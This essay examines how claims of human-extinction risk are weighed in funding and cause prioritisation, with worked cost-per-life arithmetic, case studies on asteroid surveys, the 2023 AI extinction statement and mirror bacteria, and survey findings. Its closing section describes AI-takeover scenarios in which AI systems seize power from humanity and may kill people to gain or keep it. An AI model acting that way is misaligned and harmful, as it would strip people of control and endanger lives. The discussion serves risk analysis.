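# How extinction-level risk claims figure in cause prioritisation and funding decisions

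## What an extinction-level claim is and where it enters a funding decision

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems, such as malaria, climate change and nuclear war, to decide which should get the next money or work. Foundations do it when they choose what to fund, governments when they set budgets, and individuals when they give to charity or pick a career. Some people competing for those resources argue that their cause could help prevent human extinction. Such a claim can dominate the comparison even when extinction is unlikely, because a small probability multiplied by so large a loss still gives a large expected loss. Much of the explicit arithmetic comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, and from philosophers and economists associated with it.

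### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the probability that no humans survive. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will die out eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe. A useful claim is therefore about premature extinction within a stated period, usually the present century.

Existential risk is wider than extinction risk, because it is the probability of either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, and many later writers follow his usage.

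Global catastrophic risk is the probability of very severe worldwide harm, from which recovery may be possible. Nobody has settled how severe the harm must be. In the review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population killed.

A war that killed everybody would count under all three headings, but each heading also has cases of its own:

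- **Extinction only.** Humans give way, gradually and without violence, to successors who are just as intelligent and just as capable of feeling. No humans survive, yet Greaves argues that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.
- **Existential only.** A totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and kills few people in doing so. Humanity survives, and the death toll stays under any threshold for a global catastrophe, but most people who ever live afterwards live badly. (Anyone who counts lost freedom as worldwide harm will call this a global catastrophe too.)
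- **Global catastrophic only.** The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. That passes the threshold of 10 million deaths and misses the one set at a tenth of the population. The species was never in danger, and the world recovered.

These distinctions matter because official usage differs from the philosophers'. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, "existential risk" means only the potential for human extinction. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore an existential risk under Bostrom's definition but not under the one that applies to the US Department of Homeland Security. An applicant can unknowingly confuse the two meanings and present a probability estimated for Bostrom's broader category as the probability of human extinction.

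### An invented request

Suppose that an applicant asks a funder for $10 million to work on some hazard. The hazard, the applicant says, carries a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century, and the money will cut that chance by one part in 10,000. About 8 billion people are alive. The first calculation is short:

0.01 × 1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives

$10,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = $1,250 per expected life

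Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The grant has one chance in a million of making the difference between extinction and survival, and 999,999 chances in a million of saving nobody from extinction. The 8,000 is an average over those possibilities, and no one will ever be able to identify the people saved. Funders do reason this way about more ordinary grants. *Cost-Effectiveness*, which explains how the large American grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) compares opportunities, treats a near-certain return of 3,000 times the outlay as equal to a 10% chance of 30,000 times. There is serious dispute over whether the same rule should hold when the chance is one in a million rather than one in ten.

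The phrase "one part in 10,000" can also be read in two ways. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes relative from absolute reductions. The applicant means a relative reduction, which removes that fraction of the existing risk, so 1% becomes 0.9999%. An absolute reduction would subtract one part in 10,000 from the risk itself, so 1% would become 0.99%. In that case the applicant would be claiming to save 800,000 expected lives at $12.50 each, a hundred times as many for the same money.

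Thorstad also distinguishes the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over many. If the chance of catastrophe is r in each century, the chance of at least one in N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A steady 1% per century gives about 9.6% over ten centuries. The applicant offers to lower the risk in this century only, which is a much smaller undertaking than lowering it permanently. The $1,250 figure does not depend on anything after this century.

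GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that keeps its figures up to date, puts the cost of saving a life through its top recommended charities at $3,500 to $5,500, averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024. The $1,250 figure for the invented request is lower by a factor of three or four. But that margin is thin for a figure calculated by multiplying inputs together, because an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. Few people could justify putting the chance of extinction at 1% rather than 0.3%, since it has never happened. At 0.3%, the cost rises to about $4,200, which is within the range for the malaria and vitamin programmes.

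The invented figures are in line with the ones advocates use. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that $100 billion might lower the risk over the next century by one percentage point, which among 10 billion people would save 100 million lives at $1,000 each. At the same rate, $10 million would cut the risk by exactly as much as the invented applicant promises. The applicant's cost per life is $1,250 only because it is based on 8 billion people instead of 10 billion. 80,000 Hours concedes that comparing its estimate with GiveWell's is in one sense unfair, since GiveWell's is far better researched and its own is closer to an informed guess.

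### The next dollar, and three ratios

A funder deciding how to use $10 million needs to know what the money will add to everything already under way. This is marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next unit of money rather than the average unit. GiveWell explains the difference with an imaginary distribution of mosquito nets. The first $1 million goes where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

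The example also shows diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before because people tend to take the best opportunities first. If the invented applicant got "one part in 10,000" by dividing a field's achievements by its whole budget, the $1,250 is an average, and the next $10 million may achieve less than that average suggests.

Often nobody can say directly what the next dollar will do. The importance, tractability and neglectedness method is a way round this. It compares causes by their size, by the progress that a proportional increase in resources would bring, and by how few resources they already receive. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk to an effective altruist audience, gave the method a precise form. Let V be value, S the share of the problem solved and W the work already going in. The value of a little extra work is then

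dV/dW = dV/dS × dS/(dW/W) × 1/W

Cotton-Barratt grants that the factorisation is trivial as mathematics, since the added terms cancel. The point is that the pieces may be easier to estimate than the whole. In words, with money as the resource and a supposition that others already spend $100 million on the hazard, the invented request looks like this:

| Factor | Ratio | Invented request |
|---|---|---|
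| Importance | good done ÷ % of problem solved | 800,000 expected lives per 1% |
| Tractability | % of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | 0.01% ÷ 10% = 0.001 |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar | 10% ÷ $10 million = 1% per $1 million |

A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, so the importance figure for solving 1% of the problem is 800,000 expected lives saved. When the factors are multiplied, "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Here that is 800 expected lives saved per $1 million, or again $1,250 per expected life.

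It has to come out the same, because the applicant has already told us what $10 million will achieve. Had others been spending $1 billion, the neglectedness figure would fall tenfold and the tractability figure would rise tenfold. The method does real work only when the effect of the next dollar is unknown and someone has to infer it from the size of the problem, the money already there and a judgement about how hard progress is. (Critics object to giving neglectedness so much influence over that inference.)

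In practice funders use the three factors more loosely. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* treats them as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. It reports that over a decade the organisation came to put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which proved difficult to judge over the medium term. That shift favours extinction claims, because importance is nearly always their strongest factor.

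For lead poisoning, one of Coefficient Giving's own examples, the estimates of importance, neglectedness and tractability all rest on measurements. Lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year and used to attract $10–15 million in annual philanthropy. After officials in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels there fell by roughly 30%. For extinction, the importance estimate includes a probability that no one can check against past cases, and the tractability estimate includes a change in that probability.

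### The standard appeal

The usual case for funding work against an extinction hazard has five premises and a conclusion. A careful funder tests each of them separately.

| Part of the appeal | In the invented request | Step that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard could end humanity | Some route leads from the hazard to the death of everyone | Establishing exactly what the applicant claims |
| The probability is not negligible | 1% this century | Estimating how likely the event is, then deciding how to act on tiny or poorly known probabilities |
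| The loss would be immense | 8 billion lives | Valuing prevention for people alive today, then for future generations |
| Money can lower the probability | $10 million cuts it by one part in 10,000 | Estimating what the next dollar does |
| Few others are paying | $100 million from others, by supposition | Finding out whether the area is neglected |
| So this cause deserves more | $1,250 per life beats $3,500–$5,500 | Dividing a budget among rival uses, and guarding against motivated reasoning |

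Motivated reasoning, in the last row, means weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion one has reasons to want. It can affect any row, and applicants have many reasons to want certain conclusions.

80,000 Hours makes the full argument. It puts the chance of extinction in the next century at probably over 3%. In a population of 10 billion, a 3% chance means 300 million expected deaths. It argues that these risks get little money or political attention. On the fourth premise, it acknowledges that progress is less certain than in global health, where decades of evidence show what works, but argues that the size and neglect of the risks more than make up for this. It says its main reason for caring about extinction is the value of future people, which the $1,000 figure leaves out.

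The first four premises are multiplied together, so if the hazard cannot kill everyone, or if money cannot reduce the risk, the product is zero however large the other terms are. The fifth premise, that few others are funding the work, is instead a reason to believe the fourth, because the easy opportunities may still be there. If an estimate of what $10 million will do already allows for this, adding the fifth premise separately counts it twice.

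The conclusion is also comparative, because giving more to one cause means giving less to another. The appeal can therefore have five true premises and still fail if the money would do more elsewhere. 80,000 Hours names an alternative, the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Many shorter versions of the appeal describe the size of the loss but name no alternative.

### Who decides, and what they are asking

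A foundation usually considers extinction claims at two points, first when it chooses its causes and again when it compares grants within a cause. Coefficient Giving regards the choice of causes as the most important one a philanthropist makes. Its staff start with expert interviews and background reading, then do a literature review and sometimes make a few exploratory grants. Only then do they open a fund, with a commitment of several years and a specialist to run it, so a claim that passes the early stages affects spending for a long time. The bar for comparing grants, set mainly for health and poverty work, is roughly one year of healthy life for every $50. The invented request would meet it if each person saved had 25 healthy years left.

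Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority, which is how much the world should spend on a problem in total, from marginal priority, which is how much good a little extra spending would do. Climate change may rank very high in absolute priority but lower in marginal priority, because so much money already goes to it. A society setting its budget, a task governments often face, needs to know absolute priority, while an individual or small group needs to know marginal priority. Evidence that a problem should be a global priority may not settle whether a particular organisation should get the next $10 million to work on it, and vice versa.

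The US Congress asked something like the absolute question in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress due within a year and every ten years after that. The department published the first assessment in autumn 2024 (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024).

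Governments also answer to their own citizens. 80,000 Hours points out that Americans, who are about 5% of the world's population, receive only about 5% of the benefit when their government pays to reduce a worldwide risk. About 400 of the 8,000 expected lives in the invented request would be American, so an official who counts only Americans would put the cost at $25,000 per life, twenty times the cost when everyone is counted.

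The effect of an individual's donation depends on what other funders would do without it. GiveWell describes a donor who gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell would have funded in full anyway. That frees $50 of GiveWell's money for its next choice, malaria nets, so the gift in effect buys nets. Similarly, if a large foundation is ready to pay the whole $10 million in the invented request, a private gift towards it would not reduce the extinction hazard. Its effect would depend on what the foundation did with the money it saved.

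People choosing careers offer work instead of money. 80,000 Hours suggests that 10,000 talented young people might together reduce the risks by something like 1%, and that each would save 1,000 expected lives among the present generation. If "1%" means a full percentage point, the figure should be 10,000 lives each in a population of 10 billion. The 1,000 follows if it means a hundredth of a risk of about 10%, so relative and absolute reductions are again being confused. Both figures are averages, and the value of a career depends heavily on who is doing the work. Cotton-Barratt advises people to look for their comparative advantage. Someone who would make a mediocre technical researcher but communicates well may do more by helping good researchers get their work across.

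## How extinction claims have been used to seek resources

The invented applicant requests a specific sum and promises a result, so a funder could in principle check later whether the money achieved it. Among real appeals, this is easiest to check for the search for large asteroids, which had a numerical target and a small budget. The May 2023 warning about artificial intelligence had neither, and the December 2024 warning about mirror life was mainly a request that funders not support work to create it.

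### The search for large asteroids

In 1991 the science committee of the US House of Representatives made an argument much like the standard appeal. It wrote that a large asteroid was extremely unlikely to hit the Earth, but that the consequences would be so great that it was prudent to assess the threat and prepare for it. NASA ran a workshop at Congress's request, and Morrison (1992) wrote the report. *The Spaceguard Survey*, which summarises the workshop's conclusions, attributes the greatest risk to objects more than a kilometre across and predicts that a search would generally give decades of warning.

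In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) told Congress that the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs was about ten miles wide, and that nothing so large was on an orbit that could threaten the Earth. An asteroid one or two kilometres wide would throw up enough dust to cool the planet and ruin harvests, and society might break down. Such impacts are a global catastrophic risk, but Morrison said plainly that they are not extinction-level. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century. It also reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of an existential catastrophe from any asteroid or comet in the next 100 years is about 1 in 1,000,000. Using the first figure as the chance of existential catastrophe would overstate that risk 200-fold.

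*An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe* describes the network of six new telescopes that the scientists wanted. With apertures of two to three metres, the telescopes could detect very faint objects and so complete a near-total census of those a kilometre or larger.

The sources disagree on when Congress agreed to the survey. Morrison recalls that Congress asked for a ten-year survey in 1994, in the week that the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. A NASA committee reported back in mid-1995, and NASA effectively rejected its recommendations. Morrison's 2002 testimony dates the mandate to 1995, while ECN's *NASA catalogs thousands asteroids near earth* (2011) dates it to 1998. The House held a hearing on the goal that year, according to NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008). The sources agree that the target was to find 90% of near-Earth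 asteroids more than a kilometre across. Morrison gives the end of 2008 as the deadline.

The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that the United States was spending only about $4 million a year on searching for asteroids, and well under $1 million a year on studying how to stop one.

By 2002 half a dozen telescopes were contributing to the search, and astronomers had found more than half of an estimated 900 to 1,300 large asteroids. In December 2011 Amy Mainzer of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced that the share had reached 93%, as ECN reported.

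The estimated risk fell because once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can calculate its orbit decades ahead. If they find half the asteroids and none of those will hit Earth, the chance of an unforeseen impact drops by about half. Morrison told Congress in 2002 that the survey had already more than halved that chance. By the same reasoning, a survey that is 93% complete leaves about 7% of the original risk, provided the missing asteroids are no more dangerous than those already found. Morrison put each person's chance of dying in a large impact at about 1 in a million per year, and 7% of that is roughly 1 in 14 million.

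The asteroid survey could detect asteroids but not deflect them. If none was on course to hit the Earth, people were as safe before the survey as after it, and the money paid only for knowledge. Had the survey found one that was, it would have given people more time to prepare, but someone would still have had to deflect it. The Register (2011) made this point when Tim Spahr, the director of the Minor Planet Center, announced that the risk of a large asteroid striking without warning had fallen substantially. Spahr was referring only to the ability to warn. A funder who reads that a project "cut the risk by 93%" should ask whether it changed the danger or only the estimate of it. Both are worth funding, but only a project that reduces the danger saves lives without further spending.

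The first survey's success led Congress to order a larger one, in which NASA was to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* said this might need one or more new observatories. These smaller asteroids are far more numerous and harder to find, and Morrison put the risk to each person from sub-kilometre impacts at about a tenth of the risk from the large ones. The second survey therefore offered diminishing returns, since it had to do more work to remove less risk. Although Morrison was an advocate, he told Congress that asteroids were one natural hazard among many and that it should weigh the cost of surveys as well as their effectiveness.

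### The AI statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bliss points out in *Existential Advocacy*, a 2024 study of lawyers and other advocates in the field, that the signatories included the three most-cited AI researchers. Heads of leading AI companies also signed.

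The sentence contains no probability, no account of how AI would kill everyone, no sum of money and no mention of what should get less. Its brevity made it easy to sign, since people who disagreed about all of those things could still agree with it, but also left governments free to count almost any AI policy as a response.

People often credit the statement with the public money that went into AI safety. The dates only partly support them:

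| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 24 April 2023 | The UK government announces £100 million for an AI taskforce |
| 25 May 2023 | The Guardian reports that the prime minister's office has acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety |
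| November 2023 | The UK turns its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute |
| April 2024 | The US and UK safety institutes agree to share information and testing tools |

The British money came five weeks before the statement, and the institute often credited to the statement grew out of a taskforce that already had its budget. The American executive order came afterwards, but executive orders direct agencies and do not appropriate money. ChatGPT's release is also a strong rival explanation for everything from early 2023 onwards, and Bliss treats it as one of the main reasons that existential risk suddenly entered mainstream politics. The statement may well have helped turn a general worry about AI into a specific one about extinction, and it may have protected budgets that would otherwise have shrunk, but nobody has shown that it raised a particular sum.

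No one can say how far the spending has lowered the risk. The institutes do useful work testing AI models and developing test methods, but they have no known population of dangerous systems against which to measure progress, whereas asteroid surveys can estimate that they have found 93% of their targets. Political support can also be withdrawn, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

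Other AI appeals have asked for restraint instead of money. An open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and a statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A funder would have to change the calculation used for the invented request before applying it to requests like these. Most of the loss would be whatever good the delayed or forbidden systems would have done, and little of it would appear in anyone's grant budget. A figure of dollars per expected life that counted only the campaign's expenses would therefore make the proposal look almost free.

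### Mirror life

The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and so cause lethal infections on an enormous scale. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells.

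Here too, the scientists recommended restraint: that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders make clear they would not support the attempt. They also wanted more research on the danger and wider discussion of how to govern it. A new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, set out to convene that discussion, and scientists and policy specialists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025.

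Measuring the result is harder than with asteroids. The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so its absence a year or two later tells us almost nothing. The better evidence is that some of the people best placed to build one gave up the goal. This sort of appeal also costs very little if it works early, because stopping a line of research before it has laboratories, companies and careers attached to it disappoints few people. (It does have a price, since some of the chemistry could be useful in making drugs.)

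### How the public responds to the claim

Experiments on public attitudes suggest that people readily accept most premises of the standard appeal but not its conclusion. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 participants, 143 in China and the rest in the United States. About two thirds thought that extinction in the next century would be bad. In the study that asked whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk at least slightly, 92% said yes. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among American participants and 15% among Chinese participants, though the difference was not statistically significant.

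In one study, the median American thought that 2% of global income was spent on preventing extinction and that 11% should be. These figures are a poor guide to a budget. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so 2% would be over $2 trillion, which makes sense only if people were counting something very broad, such as all spending on climate change. The finding that people want more spending is probably more reliable than the amounts they gave.

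When the question mentioned no alternatives, 63% of Americans surveyed agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In a later study, a different group of Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The samples differed, but the gap is hard to explain without the change in how the question was asked. An applicant who cites a poll in support of an extinction claim should say whether respondents had to weigh extinction risk against other priorities.

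Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to come first. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above what the same people thought the chance was. The researchers then tried two ways of changing participants' minds:

- **A smaller disaster first.** Some of 1,000 participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. The comparison brought home how much larger extinction would be, and the median probability they required for extinction fell to 9.5%, against 20% in the control group. Their priorities between extinction and five current issues did not measurably change.
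- **A lesson in expected value.** Others, in a study of 568 people, spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, and most passed the practice questions. The lesson moved neither the probability they required nor their priorities. It did affect how likely they thought extinction was, with a median of 5% against 12% among people who had not had the lesson.

The second result is that people who were taught the central step in the case for extinction work ended up seeing less risk. This counts against the idea that the public would be persuaded if it understood the arithmetic. Coleman and colleagues offer three possible explanations, and the data do not settle which is right: priorities may be fairly fixed, participants may have been unable to apply the lesson to extinction, or they may already have been reasoning in roughly this way.

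There is also reason to be cautious about the priority scores. Both experiments used a scale from −3 (strongly favouring a current issue) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction work). The control group averaged +0.54 in the first and −0.68 in the second. The question order differed between the studies, which may explain the gap. The gap was much larger than the effect of either attempt at persuasion.

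A separate set of experiments tested how bad people think extinction would be compared with a catastrophe that kills most people. The philosopher Derek Parfit had asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought that going from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because extinction also destroys the future, and he predicted that most people would disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a catastrophe that kills 80%. They counted a participant as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if the participant judged going from 80% to 100% to be worse than going from no deaths to 80%.

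| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| The future will be long and extremely good if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

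The percentages cover only participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, as most did. Parfit correctly predicted the unprompted answer. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate deaths, because the share rises when the victims are animals or when people become infertile and nobody dies (although the American result for infertility fell just short of statistical significance). A short reminder roughly doubled the share, and a description of a wonderful future raised it to a clear majority.

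Schubert (2019), in a blog post about the study, concluded that lay opinion may be rather unstable. This affects how a funder should read a proposal. An applicant who opens with several pages on how good the far future could be puts the reader in a similar position to the participants in the bottom row of the table, before offering any evidence that the project works or that the future will be that good. The same study found that people devoted to reducing existential risk consistently judged extinction uniquely bad, so an applicant from that group may not notice that most readers do not start with that view.

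### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The AI statement brought an old complaint to a wider audience. Critics say warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation, and that this suits the companies responsible. Commentators had criticised existential risk work in general on similar grounds, particularly after prosecutors charged Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, with fraud in late 2022. Bliss, who considers these commentators badly informed, summarises their view as the belief that such advocacy turns attention from existing injustice towards the fantasies of billionaires.

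Some members of the public object on similar grounds. Longterm Wiki reports that in a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 36% of those who disagreed with the AI statement thought other priorities were more important, and they often mentioned climate change.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the psychological part of the complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. This suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers.

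That is good evidence against one version of the complaint, but extinction claims could still divert legislators' time and foundations' money, which are more limited than people's capacity for worry. Bliss's interviews give the critics some support. Advocates said that some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because these seemed to divert attention from problems their own people faced. Bliss also cites 2021 figures showing that global health and poverty still received most of the philanthropic money in effective altruism. These figures rule out a wholesale diversion of funds up to that date, but they cannot show how much those causes would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

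### From persuasion to money

Participants in the surveys by Schubert, Coleman and their colleagues did not give any of their own money. The fullest source on what happens when advocates make their case to people with budgets and votes is Bliss, who interviewed 53 people in the field and sat in on 59 meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation of lawyers concerned with existential risk. The accounts of lawmakers come from the advocates who met them. Bliss also broadly shares the organisation's aims and later took part in its strategic discussions.

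The advocates said it was hard to persuade lawmakers, who would ask how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". One interviewee estimated that 99.5% of policymakers do not seriously believe that humans could die out in the next hundred years. Another said that in politics the long term means a year from now. These are impressions, not measurements, but they are consistent with the ranking in which extinction came sixth.

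Some advocates stopped expressing uncertainty when they spoke to officials. Among themselves they were quick to challenge anyone who sounded too confident, but with officials, one explained, "you need to speak a different dialect". Funders and civil servants may therefore be given a single number for a probability that was originally estimated as a range spanning several orders of magnitude, and they should ask for the range.

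Longer contact seems to persuade better. A member of the organisation taught an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi, some of whom at first found concern for the far future almost ridiculous compared with concern about poverty, hunger and corruption. In a survey at the end, the fellows rated people in the far future as the cause deserving the most concern. But the fellows had chosen to take part, their own teacher surveyed them, and Bliss describes no comparison group. Several fellows later took jobs in the field, which is better evidence than a survey answer because it requires more commitment.

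Bliss estimates that the field has raised several billion dollars or more, much of it from a handful of wealthy donors, including Bankman-Fried, whose fortune was once $29 billion. Extinction arguments almost certainly influenced some of these donors, who had spent time considering the arguments and said that they had been influenced by them. The amount available then fell steeply, which Bliss attributes to the collapse of Bankman-Fried's company and the shrinking wealth of other funders, neither of which depended on a change in estimates of the risk.

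## Establishing what is claimed and how likely it is

Suppose an applicant says that a hazard has a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A funder should check that the figure is the probability of extinction itself before asking whether 1% is right. Many published figures are for a catastrophe that kills a great many people. The chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone is a separate number, and is usually much less certain.

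### From catastrophe to extinction

Extinction risk is the product of two probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

The second factor needs its own evidence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains. People live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and some could adapt even to terrible disruption. Evidence that something could cause a disaster is therefore not enough to support a prediction of extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why intervention and adaptation would both fail everywhere.

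Suppose the applicant admits, when questioned, that the 1% was for a catastrophe. One in ten such catastrophes would end in extinction, and the rest would kill a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. Extinction risk is then 0.1%, and the average catastrophe kills

0.1 × 8,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 800,000,000 = 1,520,000,000 people

If the grant cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one part in 10,000, as before, the result is

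0.01 × 1/10,000 × 1,520,000,000 = 1,520 expected lives

$10,000,000 ÷ 1,520 ≈ $6,600 per expected life

When the 1% meant extinction, the cost was $1,250 per life. Changing only what the 1% refers to raises it to $6,600, which is more than the $3,500 to $5,500 per life for GiveWell's top charities. Nearly half of the remaining benefit (720 of the 1,520 lives) comes from preventing disasters that most people would survive.

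The cost per life saved also depends on which factor the money reduces. A project might make a catastrophe less likely, for instance by preventing a war, or make it less likely to kill everyone, for instance by storing food. If the $10 million cut the second probability by one part in 10,000 instead of the first, it would reduce extinction risk by the same amount. But it would save only 720 expected lives, at about $13,900 each, because a catastrophe that didn't kill everyone would still kill 800 million people.

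### Nuclear war's worst case

Few people doubt that a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions, but they disagree about whether it could kill everyone. Arguments that it could usually rely on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight, causing harvests to fail for years. Researchers disagree about how much soot would get there. Adjusted to a common basis, estimates from two rival groups of modellers differ almost 70-fold for the same explosive power.

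Even the higher estimates do not necessarily imply extinction. In modelling published in 2022, a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere left the world with 1,080 kilocalories of food per person per day in the second year, even if people ate the animal feed and wasted nothing at home. A resting body uses slightly more than that, so equal shares would starve everyone. But countries would not share equally, and in the same modelling Australia produced about 24% more from its main crops and fisheries than in a normal year. Billions could starve while some places had plenty to eat. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on earlier nuclear winter models, guessed that the chance of this much soot causing extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

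One low estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear famine starts with a 1.3% chance per year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, and a 4.2% chance that such use leaves the world short of food. Together these give roughly a 4% chance of a nuclear famine by 2100. The estimate then uses a one-in-a-million chance that such a famine ends in extinction.

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gave far higher figures for extinction from nuclear war by 2100. The median was 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They did not estimate the chance of famine separately, but if it is 4%, their answers imply the last two rows of this table:

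| Judgement | Chance that a nuclear famine kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Low estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Oman, for 150 million tonnes of soot | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters, by implication | about 1 in 55 |
| Experts, by implication | about 1 in 7 |

The lowest figure is hard to defend because it comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. Using it means assuming that a worldwide famine is no more dangerous than an ordinary year. The highest is hard to reconcile with food surpluses in the southern hemisphere, unless the forecasters had another route to extinction in mind. Oman's figure is at least about a specified disaster, but it is one scientist's guess. An applicant who works on nuclear war has a strong case that it is a global catastrophic risk, and would do better to make that case than to rely on the claim of extinction risk.

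### AI takeover without extinction

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power from people. Some writers treat this as almost the same as extinction, but others now think humans would probably survive it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, asked why people concerned with the very long-run future had begun to worry more about outcomes other than extinction, such as a small group using AI to seize power. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, replied that if AI disempowered humanity, the chance that humans would still exist after 2100 was more than 50% and perhaps 80% or higher.

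The main reason is that keeping people alive would take few resources. By MacAskill's estimate, all of current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on a small fraction of that. An AI that wanted power would not need to kill everybody to get it. A few AIs with a weak preference for keeping some humans alive would then be enough for humanity to survive, whether that preference came from concern, nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise made to human allies.

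Tristan Katz objected that "most worlds" could mean either most imaginable outcomes or most of the probability, and said there were quite compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. Another commenter, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill but expected the death toll to be either under 5% or over 95%.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which comes from a non-profit that works on AI safety. Given a takeover, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, made up roughly as follows:

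- **Industrial expansion, 15%.** The AIs build so much, so fast, that they make the Earth uninhabitable, and do not care enough to spare its inhabitants.
- **The takeover itself, 5% of the remaining cases.** Killing people helps the AIs to gain power or keep it.
- **A wish to kill or drastically alter people, 4%.** Training leaves the AIs with some strange preference about humans.

Many people could also die in takeovers that stop short of extinction, so Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die on average.

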